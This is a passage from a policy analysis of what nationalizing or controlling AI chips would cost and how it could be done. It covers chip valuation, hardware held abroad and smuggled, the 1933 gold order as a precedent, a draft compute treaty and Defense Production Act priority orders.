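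Capital spending is a looser check, since it also covers buildings. The market research firm IDC put worldwide spending on AI infrastructure at $318 billion in 2025, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Chip Briefing. The chips in the table cost $193 billion that year, or about $265 billion with servers included and about $400 billion with buildings and power as well. IDC's figure falls between the last two, as expected if IDC counted the equipment and only some of the construction. For 2026, the same method gives a little over $800 billion including buildings, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $1 trillion in spending on chips and data centers, most of it by the hyperscalers.

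### Three scopes

A government might buy all the AI chips in the world, only those in its own territory, or only those belonging to a few large companies. The five hyperscalers hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, but about 58 percent of the stock by purchase price. Their share by price is smaller because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips cost roughly $5,000 to $6,000 per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia's B300 costs about $17,000. The 58 percent includes both these chips and the hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia, which make up a little under 60 percent of Nvidia's output.

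Nobody publishes the share of AI chips located in the United States. Pilz and colleagues found that about three quarters of the computing power in their partial dataset was there. American cloud companies also run many sites abroad, so two thirds is a more cautious guess. Each ten percentage points of error in this share would move the central cost estimate by about $50 billion.

| Scope | Low (3-year life) | Central (5-year life) | High (6-year life) | Original purchase price |
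|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips worldwide | $400 billion | $495 billion | $520 billion | $650 billion |
| Chips in the United States | $265 billion | $330 billion | $345 billion | $430 billion |
| Chips owned by the five hyperscalers | $230 billion | $285 billion | $300 billion | $375 billion |

The last two rows overlap heavily because most of the hyperscalers' chips are in the United States, so they can't be added together.

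In the hyperscaler row, Epoch AI's price for Google's TPUs is what Google pays Broadcom, because Google has never had to sell TPUs to get value from them. At that price, all the TPUs from 2022 to 2025 cost about $24 billion. The same computing power would have cost about $63 billion at the B300's price, and Google's lawyers would argue for a figure closer to that. Broadcom's sales of TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 may give a court its first price paid by a company other than Google.

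### What an old H100 sells for

The government would owe owners the market price of their chips, regardless of their book value. The H100 is the best chip for comparing the two because it is common enough to have a resale market and old enough that its book value varies greatly with the depreciation period used.

By late 2026, an H100 bought in 2023 for about $30,700 would be worth nothing if depreciated over three years, about $11,000 over five years, and $14,300 over six. Second-hand H100s cost $25,000 to $35,000 at that time, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud bills. New ones cost about $31,000. By that evidence, the chips have lost almost no value in three years.

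Used servers have lost some of their value. CloudZero also says that a new eight-chip H100 server, typically $285,000, costs about 70 percent more than equivalent used capacity. That puts a used server at about $168,000, or $21,000 per chip, which is 60 percent of the roughly $35,000 per chip that such servers cost when new. A government would be buying servers, since few owners keep their chips loose. Keeping 60 percent of the price after 3.2 years corresponds to a life of eight years, and applying that life to the whole stock gives about $550 billion. If old chips do hold their full price, the figure is the original $650 billion.

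These prices are weak evidence of what a purchase this large would cost. Laurent warns that the published figures for used chips are mostly asking prices, which vary with condition and place of sale. One used server in China had an asking price of 3.4 million yuan in September 2026, or nearly $60,000 per chip, but SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* cautions that a single quote doesn't show the level of the market. US export controls also make H100s scarce in China.

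Barkr, which trades in used GPUs, has a better index. It compares the same models over time and includes the company's own transactions. The index rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118 in March 2026, so used GPUs became more expensive as they aged. Barkr has an interest in a strong resale market, but rental prices also rose.

An H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by the summer, according to Digital Citizen. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by the following spring, according to a summary of a SemiAnalysis article in 2ooks' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In October 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a chart of rents since January, and news reports disagree about how much it showed H100 rents rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35 percent, while a Russian report, *ИИ возвращает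 в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54 percent. The increases in the Russian report range from 9 to 143 percent, but Asianet Newsable gives that same range for how far rents stood above a six-year depreciation line. One of the two has probably misread the chart, though both report that rents rose.

A chip's value can be estimated from its rent. At $2.35 an hour, a chip that is rented all year earns about $20,600. If the rent falls by a third each year, the chip lasts three more years, and a third of the income goes on electricity, space and staff, the chip would bring its owner about $29,000 before interest. That is close to the price of a used card and twice the six-year accounting value.

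### Whether the high prices will last

Before late 2025, most of the industry expected rents for the H100 and H200 to drop considerably as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Analysts criticized cloud companies that depreciated their chips over six years. The investor Michael Burry accused the largest ones of fraud, saying they stretched the lives of their equipment to understate depreciation. *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, contrasts his accusation with the rise in rents.

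The argument that chips will lose value quickly is still a good one. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers the price of the old one. It compares the risk with Tesla's price cuts on new cars, which made used Teslas lose 25 to 30 percent of their value a year. A shortage has kept this from happening to the H100. According to SemiAnalysis, buyers had already reserved all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. If supply catches up, the price-performance of newer chips will set the price of old ones.

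Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* describes how some H100s sold for as much as $50,000 at the height of the shortage in mid-2024, before used prices dropped sharply. The date of a compulsory purchase would therefore affect the cost more than whether the chips are assumed to last five or six years. If chip prices fell by a third, the bill would fall by around $200 billion. But a government would be most likely to act in the middle of an AI boom, when prices would be at their peak.

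### Servers, networks, buildings and power

To compute anything, a chip needs a server with processors, memory and a power supply; cables to thousands of other chips; and a building with cooling and a grid connection.

An eight-chip H100 server, including its networking parts, cost about 38 percent more than the chips alone, according to one breakdown that Epoch AI quotes. Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, the largest data center in an Epoch AI summary, is a useful guide to the remaining costs. It has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt, including the chips.

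A B300 is rated at 1,400 watts, and a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A one-gigawatt data center can therefore run about 357,000 B300s, which cost about $15.4 billion. The whole site costs about 2.1 times as much as the chips. For every $100 of chips, a buyer spends about $38 on the rest of the server and about $70 on buildings, power, cooling and the network between servers. This split is rough because the cost per gigawatt comes from a site that runs Amazon's own chips.

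The table applies those ratios to the central case. Servers lose value as fast as chips do, while buildings and power equipment are assumed to last 20 years. The hyperscalers get a larger share of the buildings than of the chips because TPUs and Trainium chips are cheap for the power they use.

| Part | All chips worldwide | In the United States | Five hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $495 billion | $330 billion | $285 billion |
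| Rest of the servers | $190 billion | $125 billion | $110 billion |
| Buildings, power, cooling, networks | $430 billion | $285 billion | $280 billion |
| Total | $1,115 billion | $740 billion | $675 billion |

The government could avoid most of the costs in the third row by renting. It would then depend on landlords and power companies, as many cloud companies already do. It couldn't easily avoid the costs in the second row, because a recent Nvidia system is a rack of 72 GPUs that share processors and cabling.

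Electricity to run the world's AI chips might cost about $28 billion a year, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* in January 2026 would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, excluding building overheads. Purchases have roughly doubled the stock since then, so the world's AI chips might now draw about 40 gigawatts with overheads.

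### Against the Manhattan Project and the federal budget

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in 2026 dollars. The central estimate for the world's chips is 14 times that, and the estimate with servers and buildings is about 32 times. Even the lowest estimate, which assumes a three-year life and counts only the hyperscalers' chips, is more than six times as much.

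The American economy has also grown since 1945, which narrows the gap a lot. The Manhattan Project cost a little under 1 percent of a year's national output at the time. The world's chips would cost about 1.6 percent of national output in 2026, or about 3.6 percent with everything around them. As a share of output, the chips alone would cost about twice as much as the bomb did.

But the $2 billion was the cost of making the material. The price of the chips should be compared with the cost of nationalizing the material in 1946, which was approximately zero.

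The federal government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025. Buying the chips in the United States would take about 5 percent of that, buying all the chips in the world 7 percent, and buying all the chips with their servers and buildings 16 percent. The government found sums of this size during the financial crisis and the pandemic, so the amount alone would not stop a Congress that believed it faced an emergency.

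### Borrowing to pay for it

The government already spends more than it collects, so it would almost certainly borrow the money. Borrowing $495 billion would raise the federal debt held by the public by less than 2 percent. At a 4.5 percent rate, interest would be about $22 billion in the first year.

The repayment period matters more. Repaying a $495 billion loan in equal installments over five years would cost the government about $113 billion a year. Repaying it over 30 years would cost only about $30 billion a year, but the government would still owe about $450 billion after five years, when the central case assumes the chips are worthless. A long loan makes sense for a dam, which lasts for decades, but here it would leave future taxpayers paying for chips that no longer have any value.

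The government could also pay the owners in bonds instead of cash, as Britain did when it nationalized its railways in 1948. This would spare the Treasury from selling a huge amount of debt at once, but the government would owe just as much. The owners would object unless they could immediately sell the bonds for the full amount, and they would object to installments for the same reason. A cloud company that has borrowed against its chips has to repay its lenders on schedule, so the government would have to pay interest on whatever it delayed.

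Leasing the chips back to their users would reduce the government's net cost more than any form of borrowing. The world stock was about 40 million H100-equivalents in the fall of 2026. To cover the annual payment of $113 billion on five-year debt, the government would need about $2,800 a year from each, or 32 cents an hour. Cloud companies were charging more than $2 an hour for an H100, though that price also covers power, buildings and staff. At 2026 rents, the lease income would comfortably cover the debt, and the main risk to taxpayers would be a fall in rents.

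None of this income would exist if the government bought the chips to switch them off, or to run its own models.

### A stock that halves in months

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in a plutonium bomb, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of about 700 million years. If nobody had used the plutonium-239 that the Commission took over in 1946, more than 99.7 percent of it would still exist. Chips also work for years, but the total stock grows so fast that a fixed quantity soon becomes a small part of it.

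At the two growth rates that Epoch AI has published, 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold a year, the stock doubles every seven or nine months. Suppose that a government bought every AI chip in the world on one day and then bought no more, while private buyers carried on as before. Its share would shrink like this:

| Time after the purchase | Share of the world stock, 3.3-fold growth | Share of the world stock, 2.5-fold growth |
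|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% | 63% |
| 1 year | 30% | 40% |
| 2 years | 9% | 16% |
| 3 years | 3% | 6% |

The government's share would fall to half after one doubling of the world's computing power, which takes seven or nine months depending on the growth rate. If it bought only the hyperscalers' chips, it would start with about 71 percent of the world's computing power and fall to half in under five months at the slower growth rate. If it bought only the chips in the United States, it would start with about two thirds and fall to half in under four months. A court case over the price would probably last longer than that.

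The calculation assumes that private companies would keep buying chips at the same rate after losing all the ones they had, which is doubtful. If they stopped, the government would keep its share, but only because the industry had stopped growing.

The plutonium stock also grew several hundredfold, so growth can't be the whole difference from 1946. The government kept its monopoly on plutonium by paying for all the new material, and it would have to pay for new chips to keep a monopoly on those.

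### What the monopoly would cost each year

In the fall of 2026, buyers were spending about $113 billion a quarter on AI chips. That is $450 billion a year, nearly as much as the central estimate for the whole existing stock. Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in the year to October. If quarterly spending on all AI chips doubled over the next year, that year's output would cost about $700 billion, a tenth of federal spending, not counting servers or buildings.

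Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers suggest that $700 billion is realistic. By the end of October 2026, it had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, with $203 billion of that due in the fiscal year that begins in late January 2027. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the cost of its products. If all $203 billion went into products sold that year and the margin held, its sales would be about $800 billion. This is a high estimate, because some of the commitments may cover later products.

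Holding half the stock would be much cheaper at first. If the world total grew 2.5-fold in a year, a government that began with all the chips would need to buy only a sixth of the new ones to finish the year with half. Every year after that, it would need to buy half of the new chips.

The government might pay less per chip than private buyers do, because it would be the only customer. An Nvidia chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. If the government could force the price down to $20,000, it would halve its annual bill, but it would also take away most of the profit that pays for Nvidia's next design.

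### Buying only the new chips

If old chips lose their importance this fast, a government could leave them with their owners and buy only new output. At the slower growth rate, it would own half of the world's computing power after nine months, 60 percent after one year and 84 percent after two years. It could deal with a handful of sellers, led by Nvidia and Broadcom, instead of thousands of owners and their lenders and tenants. It would also get more computing power for its money as chips improved. Computing power that cost about $38,000 in A100s in 2022 cost about $17,000 in B300s in 2025.

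A government that wants more computing power than anyone else would do better to buy new chips and leave the existing ones alone. A monopoly requires buying the new output anyway, and buying the existing stock as well would add roughly one more year's worth of spending. Leaving that stock alone saves about $500 billion at the start and avoids all the litigation over its value.

The plan is much worse for a government that wants to stop private companies from building dangerous models, because adding to the government's stock doesn't shrink the private one. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 that sustained 40 percent of its peak speed at 16-bit precision could do about 3×10²¹ operations in three months, so 160,000 of them could repeat that run. That is 0.4 percent of the 40 million H100-equivalents that would stay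 in private hands. Developers have probably done larger runs since without disclosing their size, but a run ten times as large as Grok 4's would need only 4 percent.

Old chips also stay in use longer than the depreciation tables imply. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January. The highest-memory version of Nvidia's V100, which is nearly ten years old, was selling at a premium of about $200 because it can still run medium-sized language models, according to the Russian report on rents. In July 2026 the company Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

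If a government bought all the new chips, private companies that wanted more computing power could buy only used ones. The price of an old H100 would rise, and its owner would keep it running until it failed. If the government later decided that it needed the old chips too, it would have to pay the higher price or persuade a court that its own purchases had caused the increase.

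## Chips a purchase order would not easily reach

The cost estimates assume that a government could collect every chip it was willing to pay for. But even with the money, it would have trouble collecting gaming cards in people's homes, small clusters at universities and companies, and hardware that is abroad or foreign-owned. Together these chips have a lot of computing power, but only those abroad include enough in one place to train a very large model.

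### Gaming cards

Nvidia says that more than 100 million PCs and workstations contain one of its RTX graphics cards, which it has sold since 2018. A common model, the RTX 4060, does about 121 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 6 percent of an H100's rate. If that speed is typical, the cards add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the world's stock of AI chips in the fall of 2026. The true figure could be half or double that, because many cards are slower older or laptop models, while the best reach 40 percent of an H100's rate.

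Nobody could combine those cards into anything like a data center. When developers train a model on many chips, each chip works on a different batch of text, and then the chips exchange the corrections they have calculated for the model before starting the next batch. If the model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes two bytes, each chip sends about 200 gigabytes per exchange. A data-center network card sends that in about four seconds. A home connection that uploads at 40 megabits per second needs 11 hours, so 10,000 exchanges would take almost 13 years.

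Researchers have found ways around part of this. With Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, which greatly reduces the traffic. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 servers across three continents.

But each of those servers had eight H100s joined by fast links and could hold the whole model. An RTX 4060 usually has 8 gigabytes of memory, so at least 25 home computers would have to split one copy of the 100-billion-parameter model and pass intermediate results to each other at every step. Their owners would also switch them off without warning.

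Home computers do better at work that splits into independent pieces. In the spring of 2020, volunteers for Folding@home, a protein simulation project, supplied more computing power than the fastest supercomputer of the time. A gaming card can also run a small trained model. Exempting these cards would therefore let people keep using AI at home but would do little to help anyone build a frontier model.

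The exemption should depend on how much computing power one owner has, rather than on the type of card. US export controls already restrict the RTX 4090, a gaming card with about a third of an H100's 8-bit speed, and by late 2023 workshops in China were rebuilding such cards for servers. A company with 3,000 of them in a warehouse has about 1,000 H100-equivalents. If Congress exempted anyone with less than one H100-equivalent, almost every gamer would be exempt, but the company would not.

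The exemption would give up perhaps a seventh of the nominal computing power, but the government would avoid 100 million separate purchases of used electronics. It would also avoid taking graphics cards out of home computers, which is probably the part of a chip law that voters would notice first.

### Universities and small firms

A laboratory or start-up that owns AI hardware often has one or two servers with eight GPUs each. Whole universities have a few hundred chips. In 2024 Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s, and Stanford's Marlowe cluster has 248. The Abilene campus had the equivalent of 1,700 Princeton clusters in March 2026.

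Small holdings are expensive to buy, per chip, because much of the work is the same for every owner. Officials have to find the owner, serve notice, inspect the machines, agree on a value, check for liens and arrange removal. Suppose this costs $200,000 per site, plus $500 per chip for dismantling, testing and shipping. These numbers are invented, and the cost per site would surely rise for a very large one, but they show how the overhead per chip falls as holdings grow. The last column compares the overhead with the $21,000 or so that an H100 in a used server is worth.

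| Holder | Chips | Overhead per chip | Overhead as a share of the chip's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with one server | 8 | $25,500 | 121% |
| University cluster | 300 | $1,167 | 6% |
| Small cloud company | 10,000 | $520 | 2% |
| Hyperscaler site | 200,000 | $501 | 2% |

For a single server, the government would spend about $204,000 to acquire hardware worth $168,000. On these assumptions, the overhead exceeds a tenth of the chips' value at sites with fewer than about 125 chips.

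The government would save money by taking title to the chips and leaving them in place, as the 1946 Act allowed for plutonium. It would still have to pay for the chips, keep a register and send an occasional inspector, but it wouldn't need to dismantle anything. A university would hardly notice the change until it wanted to sell the cluster or use it for something the government had forbidden.

A purchase order works only if the government knows who owns the chips. The final buyer of a server sold in 2022 may appear only in a reseller's files, not in Nvidia's, so the government would have to rely on owners to come forward. A laboratory has little reason to hide its machines, because it needs grants and publishes papers about what it did with them. A small company that bought used servers for cash is harder to find.

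### Where the chips are

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI used this to trace the chips through customs records, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The results cover 2022 to mid-2026. Epoch AI last updated them on 12 November 2026 and summarizes them in *Geopolitics of AI*. The last column multiplies each share by the world stock in mid-2026, about 32 million H100-equivalents.

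| Location | Share of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 23 million |
| China, including chips made there | about 10% | 3 million |
| All other countries | about 18% | 6 million |

China received about 18 percent of the chips by number, but its chips are slower on average. The American share is also rising. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, puts it at 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, based on the same data.

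These figures are better than the cautious two thirds used to estimate the cost of chips in the United States. Using 72 percent instead would raise that estimate from $330 billion to about $355 billion. The figures are still imperfect because customs records show where a server arrived, and its owner may have moved it since.

About 9 million H100-equivalents were therefore outside the United States in mid-2026, enough for more than fifty simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's, which used 160,000 H100s.

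### Owner and place

If a chip law copied the 1946 Act's limit, "within or under the jurisdiction of the United States", whether it covered a chip would depend mostly on where the chip was and less on who owned it.

An American statute could not give the government title to foreign-owned chips abroad. These include chips that Chinese companies have bought and chips for national projects such as the campus of up to 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and then run with American partners. The US government could offer to buy such chips, as the Atomic Energy Commission could for fissile material abroad, or cut off the supply of new ones.

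Chinese companies rent some foreign-owned chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad. Epoch AI tracks overseas data centers that likely have Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor, Malaysia, account for about 94 percent of that capacity. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. Data centers already above that threshold have ninety days to get a license or risk losing future supplies. The rule affects what the Johor sites can buy next, but the chips already there stay with their owners.

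**American-owned chips abroad.** Google has data centers in Europe and Asia, and Oracle has one at Batam in Indonesia. Nobody has published how much computing power American companies keep abroad, and Epoch AI warns that its ownership data don't show location, but the two datasets set rough limits. Seven American companies controlled 78 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and at most 72 percent of the world's total could have been in the United States. So at least 6 percent was American-controlled and abroad, and at most 18 percent if none of it was in China. That range is equal to 2 million to 6 million H100-equivalents.

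Congress has authority over the parent company, but the law of the host country normally decides who owns a server located there. American courts apply the same rule when a foreign government tries to seize property in the United States. In 1965 a federal appeals court refused to let Iraq collect the New York assets of its murdered king, which an Iraqi decree had confiscated. A foreign court might be more willing to enforce an American law that paid the owner, but it wouldn't have to.

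Congress would do better to order the parent company to sell the chips to the government or ship them home, with fines on its American business if it refused. The company would face conflicting orders if the host country banned the export. Malaysia, for instance, wants its data centers and might not let the hardware leave.

President Trump's November 2026 tax threat shows another way to apply pressure where the government can't take title to chips. He said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers in other countries, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. He had not yet told his staff about the idea, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. His stated aim was to keep construction in the United States, not to acquire anything. But a tax of this kind applies to a company's profits at home and needs no cooperation from Malaysia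 or Indonesia.

Such a tax would mainly deter new sites. To bring existing chips back, the annual tax would have to exceed what the company would lose each year by closing a working data center. An informal request may sometimes be enough. In early November, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

A statute could apply to foreign-owned chips in the United States from its first day. For example, Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, planned to open a 300-megawatt site in New Jersey in 2026. Epoch AI includes the site in its list of large clusters and roughly estimates its size at 380,000 H100-equivalents.

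Nebius would be entitled to the same payment as an American owner. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects the property of citizens of friendly countries, even if their own government wouldn't pay an American in the same position. Commercial treaties with allies often promise compensation too, so a low price could lead to a diplomatic dispute as well as a court case.

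A Chinese company that rents servers in Virginia has no chips to take. The November rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the Commerce Department to clarify this. If the government bought the servers, it would be renting them to the Chinese company and could let the lease end.

| Chips | Could a US statute transfer title? | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
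| Foreign-owned, abroad | No | Buy them, or restrict new supplies |
| American-owned, abroad | Doubtful without the host country's help | Order or tax the parent company |
| Foreign-owned, in the United States | Yes, with just compensation | Not needed |
| Smuggled out of the United States or its supply chain | No, once they are in China | Help from transit countries, prosecution |

### Smuggled chips

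Smuggled chips are the hardest case, because even their number can only be estimated. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips in China by the end of 2025, roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. It estimates the total in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news reports say left legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells.

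The first method gives about 530,000 and the second about 700,000, and Epoch AI blends them. The uncertainty is large mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI guesses about a quarter but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

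Trade statistics provide a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, about a sixth as much. Different customs practices could explain part of the gap.

Chips are hard to count even with the manufacturer's help. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, according to news reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation, but nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so GPUs went.

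Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so a Chinese court would have no reason to return them. The US government can intercept them only before they arrive, and it depends on other countries to do so. Fortune (2025) reported that the US asked Malaysia that year to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, and that Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules.

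A compulsory purchase could make smuggling worse. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. An owner whose chips appear on no government list would compare that with the government's offer, which would be the American market price minus any discount Congress wrote into the law.

China's total computing power, almost none of which an American purchase order would reach, is similarly uncertain. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented capacity. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a later study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that gives 4.6 million, with about 1 million of it rented abroad. The later estimate fits the customs data fairly well, since about 3 million in China plus 1 million rented comes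 to 4 million.

### The gold order of 1933

The United States has once before forced millions of private owners to sell it a valuable, portable and privately traded good. On 5 April 1933, during a banking crisis, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered everyone in the continental United States to deliver their gold coins, gold bars and gold certificates (banknotes exchangeable for gold) to a bank by 1 May. Congress had given him the authority a month earlier by amending a wartime law on trade with enemies, so the courts did not have to decide, as they later did over the steel mills, whether a president could act without authority from Congress.

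The government paid $20.67 an ounce for gold, the official rate for almost a century. It paid in ordinary currency and covered the cost of transport. Anyone who kept gold illegally risked a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

Each person could keep up to $100 (perhaps $2,500 in 2026 prices) in gold coins and certificates, a little under five ounces. The order also exempted rare coins, gold held for foreign governments, and gold that jewelers, dentists and other trades normally needed. These exemptions spared most households while excluding little gold from the order.

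Compliance was mixed, and roughly half of the coins seem to have come in. By 10 May the Federal Reserve banks had received about $300 million in coins and $470 million in certificates, but the certificates brought in no new metal because the Treasury already had the gold behind them. In January 1934 the official statistics still showed $287 million in coins outside the Treasury and the banks, which statisticians then dropped from the count. That amount included coins that people had melted, lost or exported earlier, and coins they could lawfully keep, so people who broke the law held fewer than half of all the coins.

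The government still got what it wanted, because most of the gold was already in the banking system. The missing coins equaled about 7 percent of the nation's official gold stock of roughly $4 billion. Officials had also used bank records to press the largest holders. In March the Federal Reserve asked banks to name people who had withdrawn gold since the beginning of February and not brought it back, and many returned it before the order was issued.

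Enforcement in court went less well. In September 1933 a New York lawyer, Frederick Campbell, sued his bank to get back about 5,000 ounces of gold bars, and prosecutors charged him with failing to report the gold and failing to deliver it. The judge threw out the delivery charge because the President had signed an order that the law required the Treasury Secretary to issue. The Treasury soon corrected the mistake, and Campbell lost the gold.

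The Gold Reserve Act of 30 January 1934 then gave the United States "all right, title, and interest" in the Federal Reserve's gold, and Roosevelt raised the price to $35 an ounce the next day. Someone who had handed in 100 ounces the previous April had received $2,067 for gold that was now worth $3,500. The Treasury profited by about $2.8 billion.

F. Eugene Nortz, who held gold certificates, sued for the difference. In *Nortz v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that he had lost nothing, because he could not lawfully have kept the gold or sold it at a higher price. The Court used much the same reasoning in the pepper case fifteen years later.

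A chip order could copy much of the 1933 gold order, such as the small exemption, the deadline and the use of sales records. Other parts wouldn't transfer. A bank teller in 1933 could weigh a coin and knew its price, but the government would have to test a used server and decide what it was worth that week. Gold doesn't deteriorate, so the government could wait for the coins that people held back, while a hidden chip would do its work in the next few years. Owners who knew that the government raised the price of gold in 1934, after buying coins at the old price, would also suspect that its offer for their chips was too low.

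Roosevelt's order also did not cover gold held abroad. Americans could keep gold there until January 1961, almost 28 years later, when President Eisenhower told them to sell it by the beginning of June. He commanded the owners because the gold itself was in Swiss and Canadian vaults.

### A treaty with a threshold of 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that sets out how governments could gather chips in one place without buying them. It comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and tracks the chips that could carry them out.

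The draft applies to any group of connected AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. Sixteen H100s in used servers were worth about $336,000 in 2026, so the exemption is more than 100 times as large as Roosevelt's $100 exemption. It would exempt most small laboratories and all gamers. Three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold, and so would a single rack of Nvidia's recent systems.

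Each government would be responsible for finding the groups of chips above the threshold in its own territory and moving them into declared facilities, where an international technical body could monitor them. The body would also track newly made chips. To find undeclared sites, the coalition would share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and inspect places that a member suspected. None of these measures would require a government to own the chips.

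A government would first look at sales records, customs data and electricity use. These work well for finding large sites, but much less well for finding a room with 24 H100s, which draws about as much power as a small restaurant. Missing one such room would matter little, but there could be thousands of them.

The draft treaty would limit how people may use chips below the threshold. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring from 10²² upward. Sixteen H100s, running at the 40 percent of peak speed assumed for Grok 4, would take about five years to reach the ban but under three weeks to reach the monitoring level. Someone with a legal cluster could therefore do a run that requires monitoring before anyone else knew about it.

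Small clusters that work together over the internet are the bigger gap. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days without communication delays, or perhaps a month or two with them. This would break the draft treaty, which counts chips as one group when their owners connect them to work on the same task. But inspectors would still have to discover that a hundred apparently unrelated laboratories were cooperating.

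Scher and colleagues think their plan would be enough with 2025 methods, but concede that better training methods or more capable AI could make it less effective. If a developer can do more with less computing power, a cluster that was harmless when the treaty began becomes dangerous without any new chips. The technical body could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more owners with fewer chips each. At 8 H100-equivalents, the treaty would cover a laboratory with two servers, and at 1 it would start to cover people who own a few expensive gaming cards.

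## Control without taking title to the chips

The government could avoid most of the obstacles to nationalizing AI chips by controlling them without owning them. The cost of several hundred billion dollars, the lenders' claims and the lawsuits over price all arise because the chips change owners. If the government only tells an owner whom to serve first, or where a chip may go, the owner keeps the chip and the government normally pays only for what it uses. Ownership is also concentrated enough that an order to five hyperscalers would cover 71 percent of the world's AI computing power.

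Officials can't enforce a rule on a chip they can't find, so smuggled servers and rooms with 24 H100s are about as hard for the government to regulate as to buy. But American rules can affect some foreign-owned chips abroad, even though no American statute could transfer ownership of them, because their owners want to keep buying from American suppliers.

| Instrument | What the government gets | What the owner keeps | Main cost |
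|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Its own order filled first | Title, payment and other customers, who wait longer | The contract price |
| Allocation order | A say in who receives chips or computing time | Title and payment | Legal risk, disrupted customers |
| Shares in a company | A share of profits, sometimes votes or vetoes | The company keeps title to its chips | The share price, unless the company donates them |
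| Export license | A veto over where a chip goes, sometimes over who uses it | Title and nearly all domestic use | Lost foreign sales |
| Location tracking | Knowledge of where a chip is | Title and use | Software changes and inspections |

### Priority orders

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the President can require a company to fill a government order before its other customers' orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, compares this to jumping a queue. Federal agencies regularly use this well-established legal authority in defense procurement, including for software and IT services.

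The government pays the contract price for a priority order, and other customers wait longer for their chips. If Nvidia sells a million chips in a quarter and the Pentagon places a priority order for 100,000, everyone behind that order waits about nine days longer. They can't collect damages from Nvidia for the delay, because the Defense Production Act protects companies that break other contracts to fill priority orders.

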